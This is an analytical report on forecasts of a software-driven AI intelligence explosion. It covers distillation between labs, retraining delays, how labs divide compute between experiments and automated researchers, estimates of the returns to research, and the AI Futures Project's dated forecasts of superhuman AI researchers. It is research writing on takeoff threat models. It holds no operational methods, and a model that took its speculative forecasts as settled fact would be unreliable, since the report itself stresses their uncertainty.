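Epoch doesn't expect labs that are behind to close the gap by inventing better algorithms or copying the leaders' ideas. Most of a lab's compute goes to experiments, so the leaders can test more ideas, and they can copy from the followers too. But distillation mainly helps the labs that are behind. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them, 25 times what Epoch thinks it takes to distill R1.

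Epoch has only patchy evidence of how much compute distillation saves. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. A follower would still have to run its own large-scale RL, and the leaders could keep their best models private.

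Much of the fast progress in recent data is of this kind. MIRI estimated that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls up to 60-fold a year, but the later models may have learned from the earlier ones. MIRI's overall forecast for the following year was lower, at about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher, criticized the method but agreed that threefold a year, the standard figure for pretraining, was too low for this kind of progress.

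A leading lab has no stronger competitor whose models it can distill. Ho and colleagues, who excluded distilled models, estimated that software progress at the frontier increased effective compute about sixfold a year. A takeoff model that applied MIRI's rate of 20-fold a year to the leading lab would overstate its effective compute by a factor of 3 after one year and 11 after two.

Open-weight models haven't been catching up with the best closed models either. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that the gap since January had been four months, slightly wider than in October 2025. Distillation still matters to the leading lab, which can use it to shrink its own best model and run more copies on the same chips.

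Only a loop in which a model learns from its own longer thinking could advance the frontier, and there is little public evidence of one. Epoch AI notes that models' ability to reason in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, appears to be improving exponentially. A successful loop would have that effect, but Epoch doesn't think RL is driving the trend, and larger models may explain it. Ord warns that outsiders might not notice a working loop, because a lab could improve its internal models for many rounds without releasing any of them.

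### Retraining as a brake

A round of distillation can be quick if the lab only fine-tunes an existing model, but training a leading model from scratch takes about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much this training time would slow progress once AI does all the research.

Forethought's median guess is that software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. The lab would also have to retrain in half the time, which it could do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace would then double after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration would take about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most explosive scenarios most, because it raises the number of doublings needed from one to two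 if one would otherwise have been enough.

Forethought also simulated a lab that has just trained such an AI over 100 days, with software efficiency doubling every month, about ten times today's pace. The lab uses half its compute to find better algorithms and half to keep retraining. Progress is slow at first because the new training has to outweigh 100 days of older training. After 60 days, total effective training compute has risen only 1.6-fold. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the model. Forethought uses this point as a marker and does not expect it to happen.

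| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20% longer in the simpler calculation. The simpler calculation assumes labs would already have shortened their training runs as progress sped up, while the simulation assumes full automation arrives suddenly, when runs still take months. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than 10 months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter beforehand or labs can gain a lot from improvements that don't require a new model.

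Distillation by fine-tuning might be such an improvement. Forethought tentatively groups fine-tuning with better prompts and tools, which a lab can apply to the model it already has. A lab might therefore run several quick rounds of distillation between pretraining runs. If the ratio falls quickly on a model of fixed size, as it did with Llama 3.2-3B, most of those rounds would add little, and the lab would again have to wait for the next pretraining run.

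Ord's analysis of intelligence explosions treats the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, as a deciding quantity. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, capability can still grow exponentially or faster, but it can't reach infinity at a fixed date, however much each round adds. If the first round took three months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into six months. Ord thinks rounds are very unlikely to keep shortening like this for long. Pretraining improvements take months, and new chipmaking machines take decades. Changes to the software around a model can take seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

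If the first round adds 1 OOM and each later round adds 0.7 times as much as the one before, the total gain approaches 3.3 OOMs, and shorter rounds only get a lab there sooner. If every round adds 1 OOM and takes three months, the lab gains four OOMs a year. That is enough to cross Davidson's gap in one year, but growth stays exponential at a constant rate. Outsiders currently don't know how gains change from round to round or how long a round takes at any leading lab. Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and RL.

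## How labs divide compute between experiments, training and automated researchers

A lab needs the same chips for distillation, RL runs, automated researchers that think at length, serving customers, and experiments to find out which of its ideas work.

The longer automated researchers have to think about each task, the more they compete with experiments and training for chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's chips for research and development (R&D) at the equivalent of about 900,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. By Epoch's earlier conversion, a tenth of those chips could run about 1.3 million digital workers at GPT-5's level, leaving the rest for experiments and training. If a better model needed 100 times as much thinking per task, the same chips could run only about 13,000 digital workers. Running 1.3 million would then take ten times all the chips OpenAI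 had for R&D.

### What labs spend on research and on customers

OpenAI's 2024 spending is the best-documented early case. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, the company spent $1.8 billion on inference and $3 billion on training compute. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spread over several years. Epoch guessed that the period was two years, which would mean OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute.

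OpenAI spent only about $500 million, or 9.6% of its R&D compute spending, on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it did not release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their finances when they went public. Final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

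Denain and Wu had reasoned that followers should need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works for the leaders. MiniMax fits that reasoning, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure also falls to 12.2% without its Hailuo video models, whose training costs are very uncertain. So some experiments may go into getting known methods to work, which a lab has to do even if it discovers nothing new.

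The newer figures in the table below include Anthropic's, from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

| Company and period | Compute spending | Share for R&D |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $9.0 billion | at least 66% |

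The Anthropic shares are estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which subtracted the cost of serving paying customers and the maximum possible cost of free use. The remainder covers training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A takeoff model requires the amount that goes to AI doing research, which is some unknown part of the 66%. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides it.

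Anthropic also reported that customers wanted more compute than it had. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or almost $7 in revenue per dollar of serving costs. Moving chips from customers to research therefore gave up a lot of revenue, though probably less than $7 per dollar, since the next customer may pay less than the average one. Anthropic still used about two thirds of its compute for R&D. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

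A lab can avoid some of these choices by getting more chips. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers what happens if OpenAI and Anthropic both keep up that pace while the world's total only triples each year. Their combined share, assumed to start at 20%, would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's chip supply. In a takeoff lasting a few months, growth would matter little, because even at fourfold a year a lab's computing power increases by only about 40% in three months. The lab would have to adjust mostly by dividing its chips differently.

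### Whitfill and Wu's model

How much a lab loses by taking chips away from experiments depends on how well extra researchers can make up for fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale try to measure this. Their model of software progress is:

yearly increase in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is software efficiency, K is research compute and L is the labor of researchers, whether human or AI. The constant θ sets the scale, φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as software improves, and λ is a penalty for working in parallel. F is the research effort that compute and labor produce together:

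F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is the same kind of function as the earlier one for pretraining and RL compute. Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab trying to keep its costs down will use σ% more compute per researcher.

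The next table shows how research effort changes if a lab multiplies its researchers but keeps its research compute fixed, with researchers and compute weighted equally.

| σ | 10× the labor | 100× the labor | 1,000× the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 5.3× | 8.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | no limit |

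When σ is below 1, compute and labor are complements, and research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers the lab runs. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling, so Whitfill and Wu consider a software intelligence explosion plausible only in that case. At σ = 0.5, ten times the labor gets a lab most of the way to the ceiling, but the ceiling can be high. At σ = 0.8, research effort could still double after a thousandfold increase in labor.

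Nobody can observe σ directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred it from what labs bought as prices changed. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs responded by using far more compute per employee, the two must be good substitutes. The equation they fitted is:

ln(K / L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The estimate is based on 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was σ = 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab uses about six times as much compute per employee.

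Their other version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best model:

experiments = x × research compute / training compute

If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of σ = −0.10. The true elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab also runs more experiments.

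The two results conflict because they measure compute differently. The price of a FLOP fell, but the largest models grew even faster, so the cost of a full-size experiment rose, and it rose faster than wages. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. If compute is measured in FLOP, they bought more of it as it got cheaper, which suggests that they were substituting compute for labor. But they also spent more on full-size experiments as these got more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

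### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods.

| Analysis | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

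They call the results qualitatively similar in every case, but in the first column, a different way of calculating compute prices gives a value just below 1, which implies complements rather than substitutes. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.65, so it can't rule out a value below 1 either. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if this version were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate, but it moved σ from 2.58 to −0.10.

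The second column looks more stable, but it has a worse problem. Labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, a ratio they took from a report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. Wu's later work with Denain found that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs. An error in the ratio does no harm if the true ratio never changed, because the constant in the equation absorbs it. But a fixed ratio also implies that every lab could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so the data can't show how labs trade experiments against researchers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

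Both versions also describe labs from before reasoning models, when humans did the research, so they are weak evidence about a lab in which the researchers themselves run on chips. The paper is useful to takeoff forecasters mainly because it states the disagreement clearly. Forecasters who think small experiments are informative should count FLOP and expect AI researchers to speed up progress a great deal, while those who think new methods have to be tested near full size should count frontier experiments and expect chips to hold progress back.

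### How the AI Futures Model divides the chips

The AI Futures Model assumes a lab devotes fixed percentages of its compute to training, experiments and running automated coders. When a reader asked why the model didn't optimize this split, Halstead replied that he had looked at this only briefly, because he expected it to affect the results less than other things, and that he had found it hard to say what the best split would be.

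If a lab wants its best model to have as much effective compute as possible at the end of the year, it should use every chip for experiments at first, then switch them all to training on a particular date. No lab works like that, and this plan depends entirely on the deadline.

Halstead also considered an average training budget. If a company has a million chips, puts 40% of them in its largest training system and uses that system for one three-month run a year, training takes 100,000 chips on average. The company would then have to jointly choose the system's size, the run's length and the number of chips for experiments. That is difficult because a training run uses the software that existed when it started, so the best choice today depends on the company's earlier choices.

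He proposed a simpler check, asking how many extra chips the experiments would need to keep software improving at the same rate if the automated coders had one fewer. If the company is dividing its chips well, the answer is one. Halstead guessed that in his own model the answer is not one.

For example, suppose that research speed is proportional to the number of AI researchers to the power 0.3, as in Forethought's formula, and to experiment compute to the power 0.5. A lab that uses 10% of its research chips to run AI researchers and 90% for experiments would need 5.4 more experiment chips to make up for losing one researcher chip. Research would go fastest with 37.5% of the chips running researchers, but that is only 24% faster than the original split, so a moderately bad split doesn't slow research much.

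A fixed split falls further short of the best one when the AI changes a lot during the takeoff. In the model Whitfill and Wu use, the best split stays constant only if σ is 1. The table shows the best share of research chips to give AI researchers, for a lab that starts at 50% and has equal weights and no penalty for parallel work.

| Change | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
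| Each task takes ten times as much thinking | 76% | 50% | 9% |
| AI researchers do 100 times as much work per chip | 9% | 50% | 99% |

If automated researchers and experiments are complements, a lab whose researchers need to think longer has to give them more chips to keep up with the experiments. When the researchers become more efficient, the lab can move most of those chips back to experiments. If the two are substitutes, the lab should do the opposite, moving chips to researchers when they become more efficient and away from them when they need to think longer. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a lab that still gave researchers half its chips would get only about 60% of the research effort it could have had with the best split, whether the elasticity of substitution (σ) was 0.5 (complements) or 2 (substitutes).

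The AI Futures Model's median setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.87. At that value, the hundredfold gain would move the best share only from 50% to about 35%, so Halstead is probably right that holding the split fixed matters less than other assumptions. That depends on σ being close to 1, but the builders' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research runs from 2× to 201×, so experiments could limit research tightly or hardly at all.

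The table also suggests how outsiders could learn about σ. If Anthropic gives AI labor a growing share of its research chips as Claude becomes more efficient, the company probably finds that AI labor substitutes fairly well for experiments. A falling share would suggest that they are complements. Anthropic's prospectus combines the two uses of chips, so outsiders can't tell which way the share is moving.

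### Whether RL makes experiments more expensive

At first, reasoning models greatly reduced the compute needed for full-size experiments. A lab can test an RL idea by starting from a finished model and repeating only the RL, whereas testing a pretraining idea at full size takes something close to a whole pretraining run. RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining its base model, so the compute for that pretraining run would have been enough for about 27 such RL runs. At Grok 4's ratio of RL to pretraining compute, it would be enough for only one.

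Labs therefore had a brief period in which they could try many RL recipes at full size, until they scaled up RL. That may help explain why reasoning models improved so fast in their first year. The chance to run these full-size tests was a second one-time gain, in addition to the room to scale RL compute.

RL also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining runs at 15% to 35% of a chip's rated speed and RL at 5% to 20% (1% to 10% in their appendix). At the middle of each range, a FLOP of RL takes between two and seven times as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining.

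Whether that makes chips the limit depends on how much labs can learn from smaller models. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, Khatri and colleagues' RL experiments on their 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $0.6 million to $1.2 million. OpenAI's 2025 R&D compute budget of about $8 billion would have paid for thousands of such studies. If compute per token grew in proportion to model size, repeating the work on a trillion-parameter model would cost $75 million to $150 million, and the same budget would cover only 50 to 100 studies.

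The evidence on whether labs can rely on small experiments is mixed. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a long RL run from the first half. The Transformer already beat the older design in small tests, so a lab that ran only those tests would have chosen correctly, though it would have underestimated the advantage by a factor of four. But if RL gains more from a better pretrained model, as it did in chess, a lab testing an RL recipe on a small model could reject a recipe that would have worked on a large one.

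Whitfill and Wu use x for the gain from learning on a smaller scale, and x has no effect on their conclusions as long as it stays constant. If AI researchers get better at predicting large runs from small ones, x rises and a lab can run more useful experiments on the same chips. Research could then speed up without new hardware even with σ near zero, at least until the predictions stopped being reliable.

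More and better labor can save experiment compute in other ways:

- Denain and Wu note that research chips lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. AI engineers who never stop working could recover some of it, though only once. If research used chips half as efficiently as final training runs do, closing that gap would be like doubling the research chips.
- The AI Futures Model multiplies the output of experiments by research taste, and assumes that the best one in a thousand human researchers has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. AIs that matched the best would get more out of every experiment. They would still need to see how experiments turn out in order to develop that taste.
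- Building RL tasks takes relatively little experiment compute, though a lab still has to train a model on the new tasks to find out whether they help.

Labs still need chips, but each of these makes labor a better substitute for experiments than the near-zero estimate of σ implies. This is consistent with METR's tentative finding that experiment compute was unlikely to hold Anthropic back over the next year.

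In 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute budget grew while its newest model's final training run shrank, so OpenAI could also run more experiments at the size of its newest model than it could the year before. Larger pretraining runs would reverse that unless research budgets grew at least as fast.

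## What the new inputs do to forecasts of a software-driven takeoff

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems that do research improve AI software on a fixed stock of chips, and the better software gives the lab more or better AI researchers. Whether each improvement comes sooner than the last depends mainly on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

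### Why progress accelerates when r exceeds 1

Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, and the lab has done 1,000 researcher-years of work so far. Another 1,000 researcher-years will double that total, and the next doubling will take 2,000.

If r is 1, software efficiency doubles once with each doubling of effort. The next doubling of effort requires twice the work, but the lab has twice the workforce, so it takes as long as the last and growth is exponential. If r is 2, software efficiency doubles twice, the workforce quadruples, and the next doubling of effort takes half as long. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long, so progress slows.

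This simple version assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. The model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden at Forethought allows for crowding and for a shortage of experiment compute:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the exponent of 0.3 on the number of researchers in Forethought's earlier formula. Software has to double between five and six times before the pace doubles if r is 2.5, and 20 times if r is 1.2. If r is only slightly above 1, growth would therefore look much like a steady exponential, and the takeoff would depend more on how much full automation speeds up research at the start.

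### How Forethought estimated r

In their August 2025 estimate, Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. They started from one measured value and adjusted it five times.

| Step | r after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency gained per doubling of researchers | 1.4 | Epoch AI's data on image-recognition models |
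| Better software also makes models more capable | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Gains after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, tools and reasoning | 4 | Judgment |
| Chips for experiments stop growing | 3 | Judgment |
| Researchers can't exploit ever-larger hardware | 1.7 | Two estimates of progress in image recognition |
| Returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 | The pace of pretraining improvements and a guess at the limits of software |

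They then allowed r to be up to three times higher or lower than 1.2, a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of it above 1, so they estimate a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, which they put 6 to 16 OOMs away. At the median values, r drops to 1 after a little under two OOMs, and progress then slows.

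Three of the six steps use data on how fast pretraining became more efficient, and two of those three use data on image classifiers. Reasoning models enter only at the third step, through a multiplier of 1.45 that Davidson and Houlden chose by judgment. They acknowledge that they don't separate pretraining from later training, or gains in capability from gains in inference.

They estimated the starting speed-up separately. For the earlier example, in which 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast replace each researcher, their formula gave a 15-fold speed-up. Surveys of AI researchers implied 10, 21 or 28, depending on the question. They chose a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easier improvements. With these inputs, the model gives about a 20% chance that AI makes more than ten years of progress in one year.

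### What each new input changes

If the first automated researchers have to think for a long time, the starting speed-up falls. If each task takes ten times as many tokens, copies that would have worked 30 times as fast as a person work only three times as fast, and Forethought's formula gives a speed-up of 4.8 instead of 15. At 100 times the tokens, it gives 1.5. In the model, halving the starting speed-up makes the explosion take twice as long. The extra thinking does not change r, because using a constant multiple of the tokens per task slows every doubling equally.

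The exchange rate between thinking and training affects r. In the second step of the table, Davidson and Houlden assume that training a model with twice the effective compute is as useful as two doublings in the number of copies. At Ord's rate, in which one OOM of inference replaces 0.7 OOMs of training, that training is worth only about 1.4 doublings. Using 1.4 in their calculation lowers the median r to 0.86 and the chance of acceleration to about 43%. But this rate applies only where more thinking can replace training. If no amount of thinking would let the weaker model do the task, a better-trained model is worth far more than two doublings of copies.

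Distillation raises r while it keeps working, because it reduces the thinking each task needs. Davidson and Houlden include distillation in a separate estimate that counts only reductions in the cost of running models and puts r between 1 and 2. But if the gains shrink with each round of distillation, a forecaster who measured r during the first few rounds would overestimate how long the acceleration would last.

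Serial limits push the other way. Forethought's r is a ratio:

r = λ × α / β

Here λ (0.6) and α (0.5) are the exponents for parallel work and for labor's share of research progress in Forethought's earlier formula, and β (0.25) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The historical data already reflect the crowding of human researchers, so r falls only if AI researchers crowd each other more than human researchers did. If λ fell to 0.3, the exponent that Greenblatt and Lifland used for very large workforces, r would be 0.6 and progress would slow. But faster copies avoid the crowding penalty. If all the gains from better software went into speed instead of more copies, the same formula would give an r of 2.

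Compute-intensive RL makes r harder to measure. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Ho and colleagues found that software efficiency had recently grown about sixfold a year, up from an older estimate of threefold, and using the newer figure would raise r by a factor of about 1.6. But part of that growth probably came from labs scaling up RL from almost nothing, which a lab with a fixed stock of chips couldn't repeat. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives diminishing returns on RL from a fixed pretrained model as a reason progress might slow.

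RL research may also have more easy ideas left than pretraining research, because it is newer. Cunningham and colleagues point out that labs are only beginning to learn how to build good training environments, and that AI could help design them. Designing environments uses relatively little experiment compute, so labor would contribute more of the progress. If α rose from 0.5 to 0.6, r would rise from 1.2 to about 1.4. Nobody has measured whether this outweighs the cost of RL.

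### A test with today's AI

Forethought's r describes a lab where AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether today's AI, which does only part of it, could keep progress accelerating if human labor and compute stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that:

returns to research × research effort gained per capability point × capability points gained per unit of software > 1

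They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They estimate that multiplying software efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points on the ECI, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. Each ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15% to sustain a software-driven takeoff.

The best available evidence suggests less than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold speedup, which is probably too high, but even that comes to only 9% per point over those 16 points. Multiplying out the condition gives about 0.6.

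That doesn't contradict Forethought's figure of 1.2, because a better model speeds up research more when AI does more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold depends on inputs that reasoning models have made uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency across the whole training process grows tenfold a year. At that rate, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would be 7% a point, below the 9% they calculated. However, research inputs may also be growing faster. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

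The threshold could also be higher, because 15 points per OOM is the steepest slope of capability against compute found earlier for the Llama families. At a slope of 8 points per OOM, each point would have to raise research effort by 29%.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a formula that connects the condition to thinking time:

research effort gained per point = value of a point in extra copies × share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers

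Older estimates of the tradeoff between training and inference imply that one ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. Even at 30%, a lab would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 15%, the entire budget wouldn't quite be enough. Nobody outside the labs knows what share they actually spend this way. If AI researchers and experiments are complements, longer thinking would push that share up, which would make acceleration easier to sustain even though each task would take more compute. The formula leaves out software that reduces the compute needed to run each copy, so it probably understates the feedback.

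Acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose a lab uses half of its training compute for a process that AI can optimize well and half for one that AI can't improve. Making the first process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute needed to 55% of the original, and no further progress on that process could bring it below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI helps most where a computer can check the result. For the same reason, AI could get much better at optimizing algorithms without getting much better at most other work.

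Fixed hardware could also limit the gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that pretraining algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year in small runs. One explanation is that many algorithmic improvements need more compute to work. If so, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would eventually find improvements it couldn't use. But researchers may have concentrated on large-scale algorithms because they expected more chips, and might do better at a fixed scale if they tried.

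In a note published by METR (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote the paper call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They see no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### Accelerating without reaching infinity

In the standard equations, software efficiency reaches infinity at a fixed date if r stays above 1. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by adding a ceiling. Ord's argument about the length of rounds, described earlier, shows that the infinity comes partly from treating improvement as continuous.

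For example, suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If it grows in rounds that each last one unit, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, which is faster than exponential growth but always finite.

Ord thinks an explosion could go through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace set by human researchers, then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster, and finally it levels off. Long training runs and long RL attempts make the rounds longer, so they may determine how fast the second exponential phase is. Ord warns that a lab making progress at ten times the human pace would be dangerous even without further acceleration.

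Ord's analysis also limits what a measurement of r can prove. If a capability measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the usual equations would imply that it would reach infinity in a finite time. But if the same pattern continued, growth would accelerate forever without the measure ever reaching infinity. Ord treats a measured return above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it, but neither settles what will happen at higher levels of capability.

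The choice of measure also matters, because a model could reach an infinite time horizon by becoming perfectly reliable at a certain kind of task while still lacking other skills, such as learning efficiently from a few examples.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project expects a software intelligence explosion to come mainly from better research taste. Its model has three stages. AI first automates coding, becoming an Automated Coder. Its research taste then improves until it matches the best human researcher's, making the AI a Superhuman AI Researcher that can replace the lab's whole research staff. Finally, AI improves itself without human help until it reaches the limits of intelligence.

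Better coding brings smaller and smaller speedups, because the lab runs short of chips for experiments. Better research taste avoids much of that problem by getting more out of each experiment. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, improving taste is usually enough on its own to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last. This requires taste to improve faster than new ideas get harder to find.

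Suppose each tenfold gain in effective compute takes four times as much research effort as the one before. If the gain also improves the AI's research taste enough to make each experiment five times as useful, the next gain takes 20% less time. If it makes each experiment only three times as useful, the next gain takes a third longer, and the takeoff fades unless the lab gets more chips.

In December 2025, most simulations with Eli Lifland's settings did not produce a fast takeoff. The modeled chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was 26% within one year and 43% within three. This suggests that research taste usually didn't improve fast enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. Lifland raised the three-year figure to 60% in his overall forecast, mainly because the model left out the automation of chipmaking and the wider economy.

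Slow feedback makes research taste hard to train with RL, but models have still improved at it. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

### The forecasts from 2025 to November 2026

The group published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents start an intelligence explosion in 2027, and AI passes human ability in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The timelines model behind the scenario forecast a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, in 2027 or 2028, though Lifland's own median was 2030.

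The table follows the two forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder.

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data, plus a lower requirement from Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New anchors and smaller adjustments |

The December model had less AI speedup of research before coding was fully automated, and the group says this change moved its forecasts more than any new evidence did. The December model's dates for full coding automation were about three to five years later than the old model's.

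The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts in April mostly because of the new time-horizon data described earlier. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each explains about six months of the year and a half his forecast moved.

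In August, Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift and revenue as anchors, and said this changed their dates slightly. They also began to simulate the training run that a lab needs before it can use better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in their model. Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time, with a median of January 2029.

### The November forecast and its weak points

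Lifland and colleagues started their November update from METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which they converted into a 1.7-fold speedup caused by AI. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected one soonest, gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

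They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
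| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

New data drove this change and weakened the case for the modeling change of December 2025. The new model had pushed the forecasts back largely because it projected that AI would speed up research less before full automation. The estimated 1.7-fold speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

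The February 2027 date is the most fragile because it comes from simulations to which the model assigned a very low probability. When something so unlikely under a model then seems to happen, the model's structure may be wrong, and keeping only the matching simulations doesn't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. Also requiring the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 gives a later date.

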